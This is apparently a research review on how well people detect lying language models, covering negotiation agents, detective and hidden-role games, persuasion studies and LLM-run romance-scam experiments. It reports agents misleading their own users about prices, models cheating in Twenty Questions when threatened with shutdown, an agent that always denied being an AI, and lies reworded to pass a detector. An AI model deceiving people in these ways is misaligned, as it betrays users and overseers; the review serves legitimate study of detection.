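The agents also misled their own users in 14.3% of runs. The rate was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller would not go any lower, though the seller had never said so. The simulated users could not see the conversation with the other side, and a person who leaves the bargaining to an agent might not read it either.

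## How well do people detect a lying language model in one-on-one conversation?

Someone who haggles with a language model may never learn whether the price it called its lowest really was, and people who have no reason to suspect a machine can trust one for a week. Interrogation games test detection more directly, because players know that somebody is lying and have to say who. In one such game, visitors to an Italian science festival identified the lying chatbot 56.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

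### Two suspects, one liar

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) describe a detective game they ran for three days on a shared computer at a festival. In the game, one of two chatbots has committed a crime. The player reads a short case file, asks each chatbot up to four questions, and then decides which one to shut down. The game assigns the guilty role at random, and neither chatbot sees the other's conversation. Both ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

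The innocent chatbot's instructions required it to tell the truth. The guilty one's instructions allowed it to lie if that helped it survive, but warned that it could get caught. Both had instructions to persuade the detective to shut off the other chatbot.

The guilty chatbot in RogueAI can answer any question truthfully, so the solution to the riddle of the two guards doesn't work on it. In that riddle, one guard always lies, which makes his answers predictable and lets a traveller find the safe door with a single question.

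The truth could also sound less believable than the lie. In a case about bank passwords stolen at 9.30 p.m., the innocent chatbot had broken down ten minutes before the theft and stayed offline for about an hour. The guilty one had instructions to divert the conversation if the detective asked what it was doing at 9 p.m. In a sample conversation that seems to come from this case, a chatbot answers a similar question by calling it interesting and saying it was busy helping users as usual. The innocent chatbot could not truthfully have said that, but a detective might well find it more believable than a breakdown just before the theft.

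### How often players found the liar

Players finished 415 of the 467 games they started and chose correctly in 235 (57%). If every game were an independent guess, luck would produce a score this far from 50% less than 1% of the time, so players probably picked up on something. However, the researchers counted games rather than people and kept no personal data, so one visitor could have played several times, and the games may not be independent.

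| Case | Games | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive email | 147 | 59.9% |
| Stolen bank passwords | 83 | 55.4% |
| Disguised supervillain | 92 | 46.7% |
| Case not identified | 93 | about 62% |
| All games | 415 | 56.6% |

Players did worst when the guilty chatbot was a supervillain posing as a hero called Sentinel and the innocent one was the real Sentinel. They were right in 46.7% of those 92 games, which is consistent with guessing. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the false identity made the liar harder to catch by checking facts, but the differences between the three cases could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). There are also 93 games without an identified case. The totals imply that players were right in about 62% of them, so if many involved the supervillain, that case was no harder than the others.

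Asking more questions didn't clearly help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time, almost the same as the overall average. Accuracy was highest among those who asked six, but they played only 36 games. Extra questions may still help, because players decided when to stop, so those who spotted the liar early could finish at once and those with no idea would probably keep asking.

The overall score of 56.6% is slightly higher than the 54% or so that people typically achieve when judging other people's statements, but choosing between two suspects is easier than judging one statement alone because the player only has to decide which suspect seems less honest. The score can be converted to *d*′, the measure of how well people separate lies from truths, by multiplying the point on a standard normal curve below which 56.6% of cases fall (0.166) by √2. This gives about 0.24, the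 same as the average that Bond and DePaulo found for people judging people. The match may be a coincidence, since the festival's players could ask questions and had several answers to go on.

### Did the players' tactics work?

In 37% of the games, the player accused a chatbot directly, for example by saying it was lying. These players were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who made no accusation. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the accusers had already made up their minds, and that an accusation gave the chatbot a chance to deny it convincingly.

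The researchers don't report a significance test for this difference. A standard comparison of the two percentages gives a *p*-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and accusation was one of four tactics they examined, so the gap could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the accusations may not have caused the errors, because players may have turned to accusing when they had run out of better ideas. An accusation is also unlikely to reveal much, since both an innocent chatbot and a guilty one trying to survive will deny it.

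The other tactics made no clear difference either:

- In 65% of the games, players put many of the same questions to both chatbots. Those who chose correctly had done this slightly more, but the difference could be chance.
- In 43%, players asked about details of the case, such as times and access logs. They were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rest, which could also be chance.
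- In 28 games, players tried a question like the one in the riddle, such as what the other chatbot would say. They were right in 16.

Asking about facts has a weakness here because both chatbots had the case file, though not exactly the same details. In the bank case, only the innocent chatbot's instructions included the detail that a break-in would take exactly half an hour. A detective who asked both chatbots how long it would take might have heard that figure from the innocent one, but might then have taken it as a sign of guilt.

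### The liar's style

Candussio and colleagues then compared the wording of 2,269 chatbot answers, counting words, question marks and uses of 19 Italian hedging expressions, such as *forse* ("perhaps").

| | Innocent chatbot | Guilty chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedging expressions per answer | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |

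The guilty chatbot wrote slightly shorter answers, hedged nearly twice as often and asked the detective three times as many questions. It also used more ellipses, though this difference could be due to chance.

To measure how well this style revealed the guilty chatbot, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier. For each game, it estimated which chatbot was guilty from a weighted sum of the differences between the two chatbots' averages on these features. It learned the weights from four-fifths of the games and predicted the remaining fifth, and the researchers repeated this until they had a prediction for every game. It was right 75.6% of the time, which corresponds to a *d*′ of about 1.0. Questions to the detective counted most, followed by hedging.

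The researchers also tried picking the chatbot that wrote fewer words, which was right 60.8% of the time. That is only four percentage points better than the players did, and the researchers already knew from the same data that the guilty chatbot's answers tended to be shorter.

### What does the gap show?

The classifier had a large advantage over the players. It learned from about 330 games with the same model and the same three cases, and could see who was guilty in each. The players had no training, and found out who was guilty only after making their choice. Their poor results show that they didn't use the clues in the chatbots' style, though they might have learned to. A fairer comparison would let people study a few dozen finished games first, or tell them to watch for hedging and questions.

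The researchers' instructions may also have created much of the style the classifier detected. All three guilty roles included an order to divert the conversation if the detective asked about the crime itself. A chatbot that follows this order will tend to avoid specifics and ask questions back. The innocent chatbot in the email case, by contrast, had instructions that described transparency as its strength. The classifier might do much worse against a chatbot instructed to give a confident false alibi.

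GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones may lie in a different style. The players were whoever happened to stop at the computer, they played in Italian, and their experience with chatbots is unknown. Candussio and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also acknowledge that answers from the same game aren't independent, which makes the differences in style look more certain than they are. The game would be easy to repeat with other models and instructions.

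### Games without human judges

Some similar-sounding research involves no human players. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models play a version of Twenty Questions. The model chose an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answered general questions about it. The researchers then copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy. An honest model would say yes in exactly one copy, so a model that said no in all of them had cheated.

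None of the models cheated when given only the rules, and they rarely did when also told how they could lose. When they were told that a losing model would be shut down, Gemini 2.5 Flash cheated in about 27% of games and Qwen-3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. Software asked a fixed list of questions and scored the answers, although the paper's subtitle refers to "human-AI games", so the experiment did not test whether people notice the lies.

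A human player would have had little chance of noticing the lie. If the model has chosen the pear, it can honestly say no to the other three fruits, so the player can't tell a false no from a true one. The rules also end the game before the player can ask about every object. A player who hears three denials, one of them false, will conclude that the answer is the fourth fruit. Detecting the lie requires comparing copies of the conversation, which an ordinary player can't do.

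Marioriyad and colleagues compare their framework with OpenDeception, a framework by Wu, Gao and colleagues for studying deception in conversations between people and AI. OpenDeception uses language-model agents to simulate the people, so it doesn't measure human detection either.

In *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026), 33 people questioned a suspect played by a language model. They rated two versions of the game about equally on questions such as whether the suspect gave up the truth too easily. These ratings measure how convincing the suspect was as a character, not how many of its lies the players caught.

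### Are models more convincing liars than people?

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid to persuade. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers to each question, while chatting with either a person or the model. For each question, the software secretly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money when quiz takers followed their advice.

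The quiz takers had a mild warning. They knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

| Partner argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude was better than paid people at leading quiz takers to a wrong answer, by about 10 percentage points, and was also better at leading them to the right one. Quiz takers rejected 54% of Claude's bad advice and 11% of its good advice, compared with 65% and 15% for human partners. If rejecting advice counts as flagging it as bad, these figures give a *d*′ (a measure of how well people told bad advice from good) of about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for human partners. Most of Claude's advantage therefore seems to have come from making people more willing to follow advice in general, and little of it from making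 bad advice harder to recognise.

Both values of *d*′ are much higher than in RogueAI, but the quiz takers weren't necessarily better at detecting lies. Someone who already knows the answer can reject bad advice without thinking about the adviser's honesty. Others may have agreed with a wrong answer because they would have chosen it anyway. The study measured how often people were misled, not which messages they thought were deceptive.

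Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while human partners' influence did not. Liu and colleagues' analysis of the messages suggests that Claude was persuasive because it expressed more conviction than people did. In RogueAI, the liar hedged more than the honest chatbot, so a festival player who learned to treat hedging as a warning sign would have been badly prepared for Claude.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers also measured changes in beliefs and behaviour, across nine experiments with 10,101 people in total. When they prompted the model to use manipulative tactics, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant, so the results provide little evidence about lying.

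Apparently, researchers have not yet asked people to question both a current model and a human liar and judge whether each statement is true. Such an experiment would measure hit rates and false-alarm rates for both, and show whether models really are harder to catch.

### What a warning changes

Players of RogueAI knew that one chatbot was guilty, but people asking for advice usually have no such warning. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface called DISARM, which pointed out during the conversation the model's hidden incentives and its manipulative tactics, such as flattery. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's aim than those of people who saw no such warnings. They also rated the advice as more biased and the model as less reliable.

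This is good evidence that people resist manipulation better when a warning points it out. But everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative model, so it doesn't show that the warnings helped people tell honest advice from dishonest advice. Warnings that made people suspicious of everything could have had the same effect.

The researchers' preliminary interviews show how much detection depends on an experiment's design. Twelve people tried an early version, and they often recognised the manipulation without help because the model was so obvious. The researchers then made it subtler for the main study. One participant said "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how," and couldn't explain the pressure until the labels appeared.

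### A week of texting with a machine

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested whether language models could run romance-baiting scams, in which criminals build a victim's trust over weeks of messages before suggesting a fake investment. The researchers recruited people from a university community for what they described as a study of how relationships form online, and did not warn them that a partner might be a language model. Each participant texted with two partners on WhatsApp, one a person and the other a language-model agent, for at least 15 minutes a day with each over seven days. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

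The agent posed as a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation so the agent could refer back to it. Other software split long messages, added typing errors and delayed the replies. If a participant went quiet, the agent could restart the conversation. The researchers told the agent not to reveal that it was an AI.

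The human partners had similar invented backgrounds and followed the same general plan, so participants heard false life stories from both the human and the model. The human partners were recruited from a university and had six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat. Press coverage made the recruits sound more formidable than they were. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) calls the human partner a scammer.

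At the end of the week, participants reported more emotional trust in the agent than in the person, and a stronger sense of connection with it. The agent also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of online trust, but those differences could be due to chance. Most participants sent the agent far more messages than they sent the person, and one described it as "a very good listener".

Some of this trust probably depended on the false identity. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* reports on an analysis of 334 people, who felt less close to their partner when they believed it was an AI, even when the partner was human.

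On the last day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the fake investment platform. The agent succeeded with 46% of participants and the person with 18%, or about ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but with so few people that depends on how many installed both apps, which the paper doesn't report. A standard test for paired data gives a *p*-value of about 0.03 if all four who installed the person's app also installed the agent's, and about 0.18 if none of them did. The agent also recommended a productivity app and the person a puzzle app, so some people may have found the agent's app more useful.

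### Did anyone suspect it?

Some participants briefly wondered whether the agent was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. Gressel and colleagues don't say how many, but nearly all of those who expressed doubt decided it was human. The agent made some serious mistakes, including forgetting a participant's name and introducing itself a second time, but it apologised for being forgetful and people accepted the excuse.

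The researchers then revealed that one of the two partners was an AI and asked which. This time, 20 of the 22 participants got it right. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see events as obvious once the outcome is known. That bias may explain why the warning signs later seemed clear, but not why participants picked the right partner. If the messages had contained no clues, about half of them would have guessed wrong. The participants must have had enough information to identify the agent. They probably hadn't used it earlier because nothing had prompted them to consider whether a partner was an AI, which is what Levine's truth-default theory predicts.

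Participants also had an easier task than the festival's players. They only had to recognise a machine, and they had a week of messages from a human to compare with the agent's. The festival's players had to work out which of two machines was lying after a handful of answers.

Asking the agent whether it was an AI didn't help. When one participant asked whether it was using AI to write its answers, it said that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. The researchers later gave the agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model five such questions, 20 times per question. None admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

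Newer commercial models may be harder to misuse in this way. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested romance scams in a simulated online environment and found that the most advanced models' safeguards were effective. Very small models weren't capable enough to run the scams on their own. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download, could run the scams and did not refuse, and they cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

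## Can people find the language model that is lying in a group game?

In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the rest are bystanders. The mafia know each other, while bystanders know only their own role. Everyone talks and votes to eject one player each day, and the mafia remove a bystander each night. The bystanders win by ejecting the whole mafia, and the mafia win if enough of them survive. Werewolf is much the same, with wolves instead of mafia and special roles such as a seer, who can secretly check one player's identity each night. In Among Us, impostors kill crewmates on a map while the crewmates complete tasks, and the players meet to talk and vote when someone reports a body.

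These hidden-role games suit research on deception because the rules allow lying and the software records every role, message and vote. In the one-on-one questioning that Candussio and colleagues studied, each festival visitor decided alone which chatbot to shut down. A Mafia player who identifies the liar still has to convince the others, while the liar can accuse someone else or keep quiet and let the bystanders turn on each other.

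Several research groups have had people and language models play group games that involve lying. They have mostly measured who won or whether people could tell which player was the machine, rather than whether people noticed that a model was lying.

### A Mafia player that decides when to speak

In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) ran 21 games of Mafia with 64 people in total and one language-model agent in each game. Each game had 7 to 12 players, including two or three mafia. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

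Most game-playing agents speak when their turn comes, but this one had to decide when to speak. A first prompt contained the conversation so far and had the model choose whether to send a message or wait. The prompt also included encouragement to talk if the agent had sent less than 1/*n* of the messages, where *n* was the number of players still in the game, or an instruction to let others have their turn if it had sent more. When the model chose to speak, a second prompt had it write a short, casual message in the other players' style. The agent then waited one second per word to simulate typing.

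The agent sent about 4.3 messages per day phase, close to the human average of 4.5. This probably helped it avoid some suspicion regardless of what it said, because the group disproportionately ejected the most talkative players. Some of those players may have talked more because others were already accusing them.

The agent won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as a bystander, but this is weak evidence that it lied well. The mafia win as a team, so a member can be ejected on the first day and still win. The agent was also mafia in only five or six games, if the software assigned roles at random.

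Players knew from the start that one of them was an AI, and 59.6% of their guesses after the game identified it correctly. That is about four times the 15% expected from random guessing, since each person had nearly seven other players to choose from on average. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people struggle to detect the agent. Players may have recognized it by its longer messages, which averaged 11 words, compared with four for theirs.

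Nobody asked the players who they thought was mafia, but their votes are a reasonable substitute. The published data include every vote, so researchers could compare how often bystanders voted against the agent when it was mafia (the hit rate) and when it was innocent (the false-alarm rate).

### Groups that hunt for machines

Groups can do well at spotting machines when that is the only aim of the game. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had US middle-school students chat with AI doubles that pretended to be them, one per student. The students cast 79.3% of their votes against doubles on the first day and 86.7% on the second, even though the doubles had learned more about them by then. The improvement could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

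With three students and three doubles, a student voting at random would also pick a double 60% of the time, and each student had an easy target in the double that claimed to be them.

The students increasingly worked as a team. Messages coordinating votes rose from 13% to 24% of the total, and some students asked questions that only someone in the room could answer, such as the colour of the wall. Schumacher and colleagues point out that students may have followed the majority instead of judging for themselves. If one student spots a double and two friends copy the vote, that counts as three correct detections.

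People have more trouble when they don't know how many machines are present. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and models into four-member rooms for three-minute chats, then asked them who was human. Half of the participants whom people named as human were models.

Even a player who could always identify the language models in a game of Mafia could not tell from that alone which were mafia, because a model can also play an innocent bystander.

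### Werewolf against experienced players

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test of lying in *Multi-agent KTO*. They trained a model for nine-player Werewolf and tested it against 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. The model won seven games out of ten when it played all three wolves against human villagers, and five out of ten when it played all six villagers against human wolves.

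Experienced players often failed to stop a team of lying models. But with only ten games, the model wolves' true win rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so they may have been no better than the human wolves, who won five games.

The model could learn from its training which lies work. It first trained on expert players' games and strategy advice, including how a wolf can pose as the seer, and then played against other models. Training used the speech of players the group ejected as examples to avoid, which made a wolf's unconvincing story less likely in later games. CICERO had no such opportunity because its practice games contained no messages.

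A win rate doesn't measure how many villagers saw through the wolves. Villagers who lost might have found one wolf quickly and been beaten by the other two, or lost their seer on the first night. In 51 recorded games by expert players, 76.7% of villagers' votes went to a wolf. The same figure for people facing the model's wolves would show whether those wolves were harder to find, but Ye and colleagues report only win rates for those games.

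In 30 games with people and models mixed on both sides, the trained model won 61.8% of its games, and the people won an average of 54% of theirs. The difference could be due to chance.

The human players judged whether each other player was a person or an AI. They correctly identified the trained model as an AI 48.9% of the time and GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. Ye and colleagues take the first figure, which is just below chance, as a sign that the model passed for human, but it means little without the share of human players who were also mistaken for AIs.

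### Do some agents attract less suspicion?

In *MultiMind*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built an agent explicitly to avoid suspicion in a five-player version of One Night Ultimate Werewolf with one night and one vote. Before speaking, the agent estimated how likely each of the other players was to think it was the werewolf. It then searched for the combination of accusations, statements of support and emotional tones that would minimize the total of these estimates.

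Eight volunteers each played ten games with four AI players, drawn from this agent and four simpler ones. The people's votes are the closest thing to a measure of suspicion:

| Player | Human votes received per game | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MultiMind | 0.19 | 42.2% |
| Simplest agent | 0.32 | 26.2% |
| People | – | 40.0% |

A person with one vote and four opponents gives each opponent a quarter of a vote on average, however good their judgement. The figures can therefore show that people suspected one agent less than another, but not whether they found the werewolf. Each agent filled about 64 seats, so the gap is between roughly 12 votes and 20, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also don't separate the votes by role, so the figures don't show whether an agent reduced suspicion while innocent, which helps its team, or as the werewolf, which deceives people.

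The volunteers were at an unusual disadvantage because software analyzed their faces and voices and passed the emotions it detected to the agents, while the agents' own emotions were just labels the agents chose.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, put one person in each Werewolf game with seven models. When the person was one of the two wolves, the wolves won 8 of 10 games, against 9 of 20 in comparable games with only models. When the person was on the good side, the good side won 7 of 10, against 18 of 20 without a person. These results give no sign that models are better than people at lying or detecting lies, but there were too few games to show that people are better.

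Games that He and colleagues ran between language models support the idea that a quiet liar is harder to catch. They used a questionnaire to place each model on a scale from accommodating to persuasive. The wolves won 45% of games in two line-ups with accommodating wolves and 10% in two with persuasive wolves. However, changing the wolves also changed which models played the seer and the witch, so the wolves' style may not explain the whole difference. The voters were also models, and people might react differently to a pushy player.

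### What an automated detector missed

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 Mafia games among GPT-4o agents with 28 earlier games among people. They removed the roles from the transcripts and asked another model, GPT-4 Turbo, to name the two mafia members. Each game was split into several transcripts, one running to the end of the first day, one to the end of the second, and so on, for a total of 111 from model games and 87 from human games.

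| | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Expected from guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Expected from guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Messages per game | 269 | 73 |
| Words per message | 110 | 6 |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better than people did. The difference is small, though, and partly arises because guessing was slightly easier in the human games. A standard test gives *p*-values of about 0.4 for naming at least one mafia member and 0.3 for naming both. These tests treat every transcript as independent, but the same game appears up to four times, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-values suggest. In games that reached a fourth day, the detector did better on the models, naming at least one mafia member in seven of nine games, compared with five of eight for people.

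Even a large difference would be weak evidence about human players. The detector read finished conversations and couldn't question anyone. It also relied on the bystanders, citing the votes and accusations against a player as reasons for suspicion. If GPT-4o bystanders accuse the wrong players, the detector gets worse clues, and the mafia look like better liars than they are. A model might also be easier to spot among people who write six words at a time than among nine copies of itself.

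A person could not have followed the model games. They averaged nearly 30,000 words over about eight minutes of daytime discussion, compared with about 430 words in the human games.

### Vague answers instead of lies

Kao and colleagues counted everything the mafia said as lying. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) studied how models deceive. They ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2 and had Google's Gemini model sort deceptive messages by type.

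Equivocation, or vague and noncommittal language, made up 91.2% of them. For example, an impostor might say it was near the storage room earlier but didn't really see what happened. Only 2.2% were falsifications, such as an invented alibi, and 0.7% were concealment, or leaving out an important fact. Gemini couldn't classify the rest.

If these proportions are right, a listener who flagged only false statements, and caught all of them, would catch about one deceptive message in 45. One provably false alibi can be enough to expose an impostor, but many impostors may never give one. About 98% of their messages were suggestions or requests, such as proposing that everyone check a certain room, which can't be true or false. Treating vagueness as a sign of guilt might not help either, because equivocation was also the most common type among the crewmates.

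The findings on the rare types of deception are the least certain. Milkowski and Weninger checked Gemini against human judgements on 50 messages and found 86% agreement, but a sample of that size would contain only about one falsification. Concealment is particularly hard to recognise from a message alone because the deception lies in what the message leaves out.

Impostors equivocated more in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But those games also tend to have more meetings, and so more messages of every kind. No type of deception predicted who won. Impostors won most games, helped by rules that let them kill crewmates between meetings.

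Llama 3.2 is an old model, and newer ones sometimes tell outright lies. In *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models that can process images played Among Us inside Minecraft. Some of the most successful impostors relied heavily on false statements, including invented alibis and accusations against innocent players. Some versions of the agents had worked examples of deceptive tactics in their prompts, which may partly explain this. A listener who checks alibis would have had many more false ones to catch in these games, but all the listeners were models.

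### Deception without words

Other successful impostors in Minecraft deceived mostly through movement, pretending to carry out tasks or wandering like ordinary crewmates. Ahn and colleagues found that this behavior distinguished winning models from losing ones more clearly than any kind of talk did.

Models also deceive through their moves in Avalon, where players choose teams for a series of missions and evil players try to get onto a team and sabotage it. An evil player can let the first missions succeed to gain the others' trust, then sabotage a later one. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) found that evil models did this in nine of 12 games when they had a medium or large reasoning budget. With a small budget, they did it in none of six games in the same experiment and in 27 of 76 games elsewhere in the study. The larger sample is the better comparison.

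Players' moves can also reveal who is lying. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) built an agent for the good side in Avalon that uses votes and mission results to calculate the probability that each player is evil. A language model reads the conversation but can only raise or lower those probabilities. The agent won 67% of its games in a study with novice human players.

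Rahimirad and colleagues give a simple example of the reasoning. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a mission that fails, and then Carol and Dave go on another that fails. Each pair must contain an evil player, so Eve is innocent, whatever anyone says about her. If the evil players had let both missions succeed, the results would not have shown that anyone was innocent.

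## What gives a lying language model away, and what helps people see it?

Listeners seldom have evidence as strong as Avalon's mission results. They can look at how an agent phrases its messages, whether its statements are consistent, and whether they match its offers and moves. Phrasing is the least reliable clue because it differs between models. Offers and moves are harder to fake because a liar who changes them usually has to give something up.

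### How the wolves talked

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 speeches from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. The players were 12 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers compared only the 1,394 speeches by ordinary wolves with the 1,791 by ordinary villagers, because special roles affect how players talk. A seer, for example, has to report whom it has checked. They counted words in 12 categories and adjusted for which model was speaking and the length of the speech.

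Nine of the 12 categories still showed a difference:

| Category | Extra hits per 100 words for wolves |
|---|---|
| References to others | +0.147 |
| Emotional intensification | +0.139 |
| Certainty | +0.074 |
| Uncertainty | +0.072 |
| Hedging | +0.059 |
| Logical reasoning | +0.056 |
| References to oneself | +0.036 |
| Trust | +0.018 |
| Aggression | −0.122 |

Wolves used more words of certainty and more words of uncertainty than villagers, so neither is a simple warning sign. The differences are also tiny. The largest is about one extra word in 700, and each speech was much shorter than that because the game cut it off at 240 characters. A randomly chosen wolf's speech would score higher on emotional intensification than a randomly chosen villager's about 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

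Even in that category, the difference comes almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"), and removing it reduces the difference from 0.139 to 0.002. One wolf used the word to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which is a judgement about evidence rather than an expression of emotion.

Human readers found somewhat clearer signs. Three people rated 392 of the speeches from 0 to 3 on several qualities, without knowing who the wolves were. After the same adjustments, wolves scored 0.42 points higher for over-explaining themselves and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy. They also talked about themselves more and showed more emotion. The readers didn't have to guess who was a wolf, so their ratings don't measure how well people detect one.

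The study doesn't measure lying directly either, because nobody checked whether the speeches were true. The differences it found are signs of being a wolf, which only overlaps with lying, since a wolf can tell the truth and a villager can say something false by mistake.

### Would the same signs work on the next model?

Cui and colleagues trained a program to recognise wolves from one model's speeches, then tested it on the other models' speeches. It was right 95.9% of the time on the first model's speeches, but that figure is inflated because its training included those speeches and their answers. On the other models' speeches it was right 52.7% of the time, where guessing would score about 50%, which suggests that it mostly learned one model's habits.

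Five language models acting as judges also had trouble. They classified a single speech correctly 53% to 61% of the time with no examples, and 61% to 70% of the time with two labelled speeches per role from the same speaker. Knowing how a particular model talks as a wolf and as a villager seems to help, but a person who meets a new agent rarely has labelled examples of its lies.

These signs may not carry over to other games. Wolves hedged more than villagers, as RogueAI's guilty chatbot did, but Claude sounded confident in the quiz experiment. The word *tai* doesn't help someone playing in English. Other programs in the Werewolf study could tell seers, witches and other special good roles from ordinary villagers 89.8% of the time, slightly better than they could tell wolves from villagers. Much of what such programs detect is therefore the vocabulary of a role, which changes with the rules.

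A cue can also disappear unintentionally when a company releases a new model. Sometimes developers deliberately train it out. Ye and colleagues trained their Werewolf model to avoid the kind of speech that got players ejected, so any verbal habit that experienced players noticed would have become less common. Rewording can also hide a lie's style. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), a language model rephrased lies that people had written, and most of the reworded lies passed a text-based lie detector.

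### Comparing one statement with another

A contradiction is a better clue to a lie than wording is, because it doesn't depend on the speaker's style. If a seller's agent tells one buyer that its minimum is 70 and another that it is 60, for the same item on the same day, at least one statement is probably false. Gratch and colleagues point out that customers could expose a company that lies to them in different ways by comparing what they were told. A single customer might do the same by asking the agent again in a second conversation.

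But language models also contradict themselves by accident, so CICERO's confused messages may have made players trust it less. And a careful lie can be perfectly consistent, as the fixed-pie lie is.

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks with the help of language-model agents that the researchers had secretly rigged to mislead them. People noticed something wrong 24.3% of the time when they rated the agent's output as inconsistent with what they expected, and 6.9% of the time when they didn't. This may only mean that people who had noticed a problem rated the output as less consistent afterwards.

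### Offering to swap

A negotiator can test some claims by making an offer. In the earlier fruit example, the woman wants only the apples but says she likes all fruit equally. She proposes to keep the three apples and give the man the three oranges. Gratch and colleagues suggest he propose the reverse.

| | Her value, by her claims | Her true value | His value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the apples | $15 | $30 | $15 |
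| She takes the oranges | $15 | $0 | $15 |

She has no reason to mind if she has told the truth, but if she has lied, she must either accept a worthless basket or take back what she said about her preferences. The man risks nothing, because he values both halves equally.

The same test works on a more elaborate lie. In the IAGO trading game, the lying agent claimed to have the same values as the person and asked for all the iron, all the gold and three shipments of bananas. Suppose the person offers to take that bundle and leave the agent the rest. By its claimed values, the agent should welcome the swap, which would raise its score from 24 points to 26, but its real score would fall from 41 to 9. If the agent agreed, the person would lose only two points.

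A refusal doesn't prove that the woman is lying, since someone who is truly indifferent has no reason to agree to a swap either. The man can make a refusal more revealing by adding a dollar. If her claims were true, she would then get $16 instead of $15, so an honest partner should accept. She would actually get $1 instead of $30.

The test has other limits:

- It can't expose a false minimum price, because when price is the only issue there is nothing to swap.
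- It needs a stated preference. The agent that Lewis and colleagues trained never said it liked books, so it had no claim to contradict.
- A language model can invent an excuse, such as a customer who has already ordered the apples.
- Accepting the swap doesn't prove honesty. An agent that gives way too easily, like those that Cosentino and colleagues studied, might agree to a swap that ruins its own deal.

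Gratch and colleagues proposed the swap as something a tutoring program could teach, and they report no experiment on whether people can use it.

### Judging a Diplomacy proposal by its consequences

In Diplomacy, a player can compare a promise with the sender's orders only when it is too late to prevent the harm. Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector to warn the recipient beforehand, based on what would happen if the sender broke the promise.

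In one of their examples, Austria offers another player support for an attack on Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria. The software first translates the message into two sets of moves, what Austria wants the recipient to do and what Austria promises in return. It then uses CICERO's value function, the part of CICERO that estimates how well a player will do after a given set of moves. Let *R* be the recipient's expected result and *S* the sender's. The software calculates three quantities:

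bait = *R*(help, promise kept) − *R*(own plan, promise kept)

switch = *R*(help, promise kept) − *R*(help, promise broken)

edge = *S*(help, promise broken) − *S*(own plan, promise broken)

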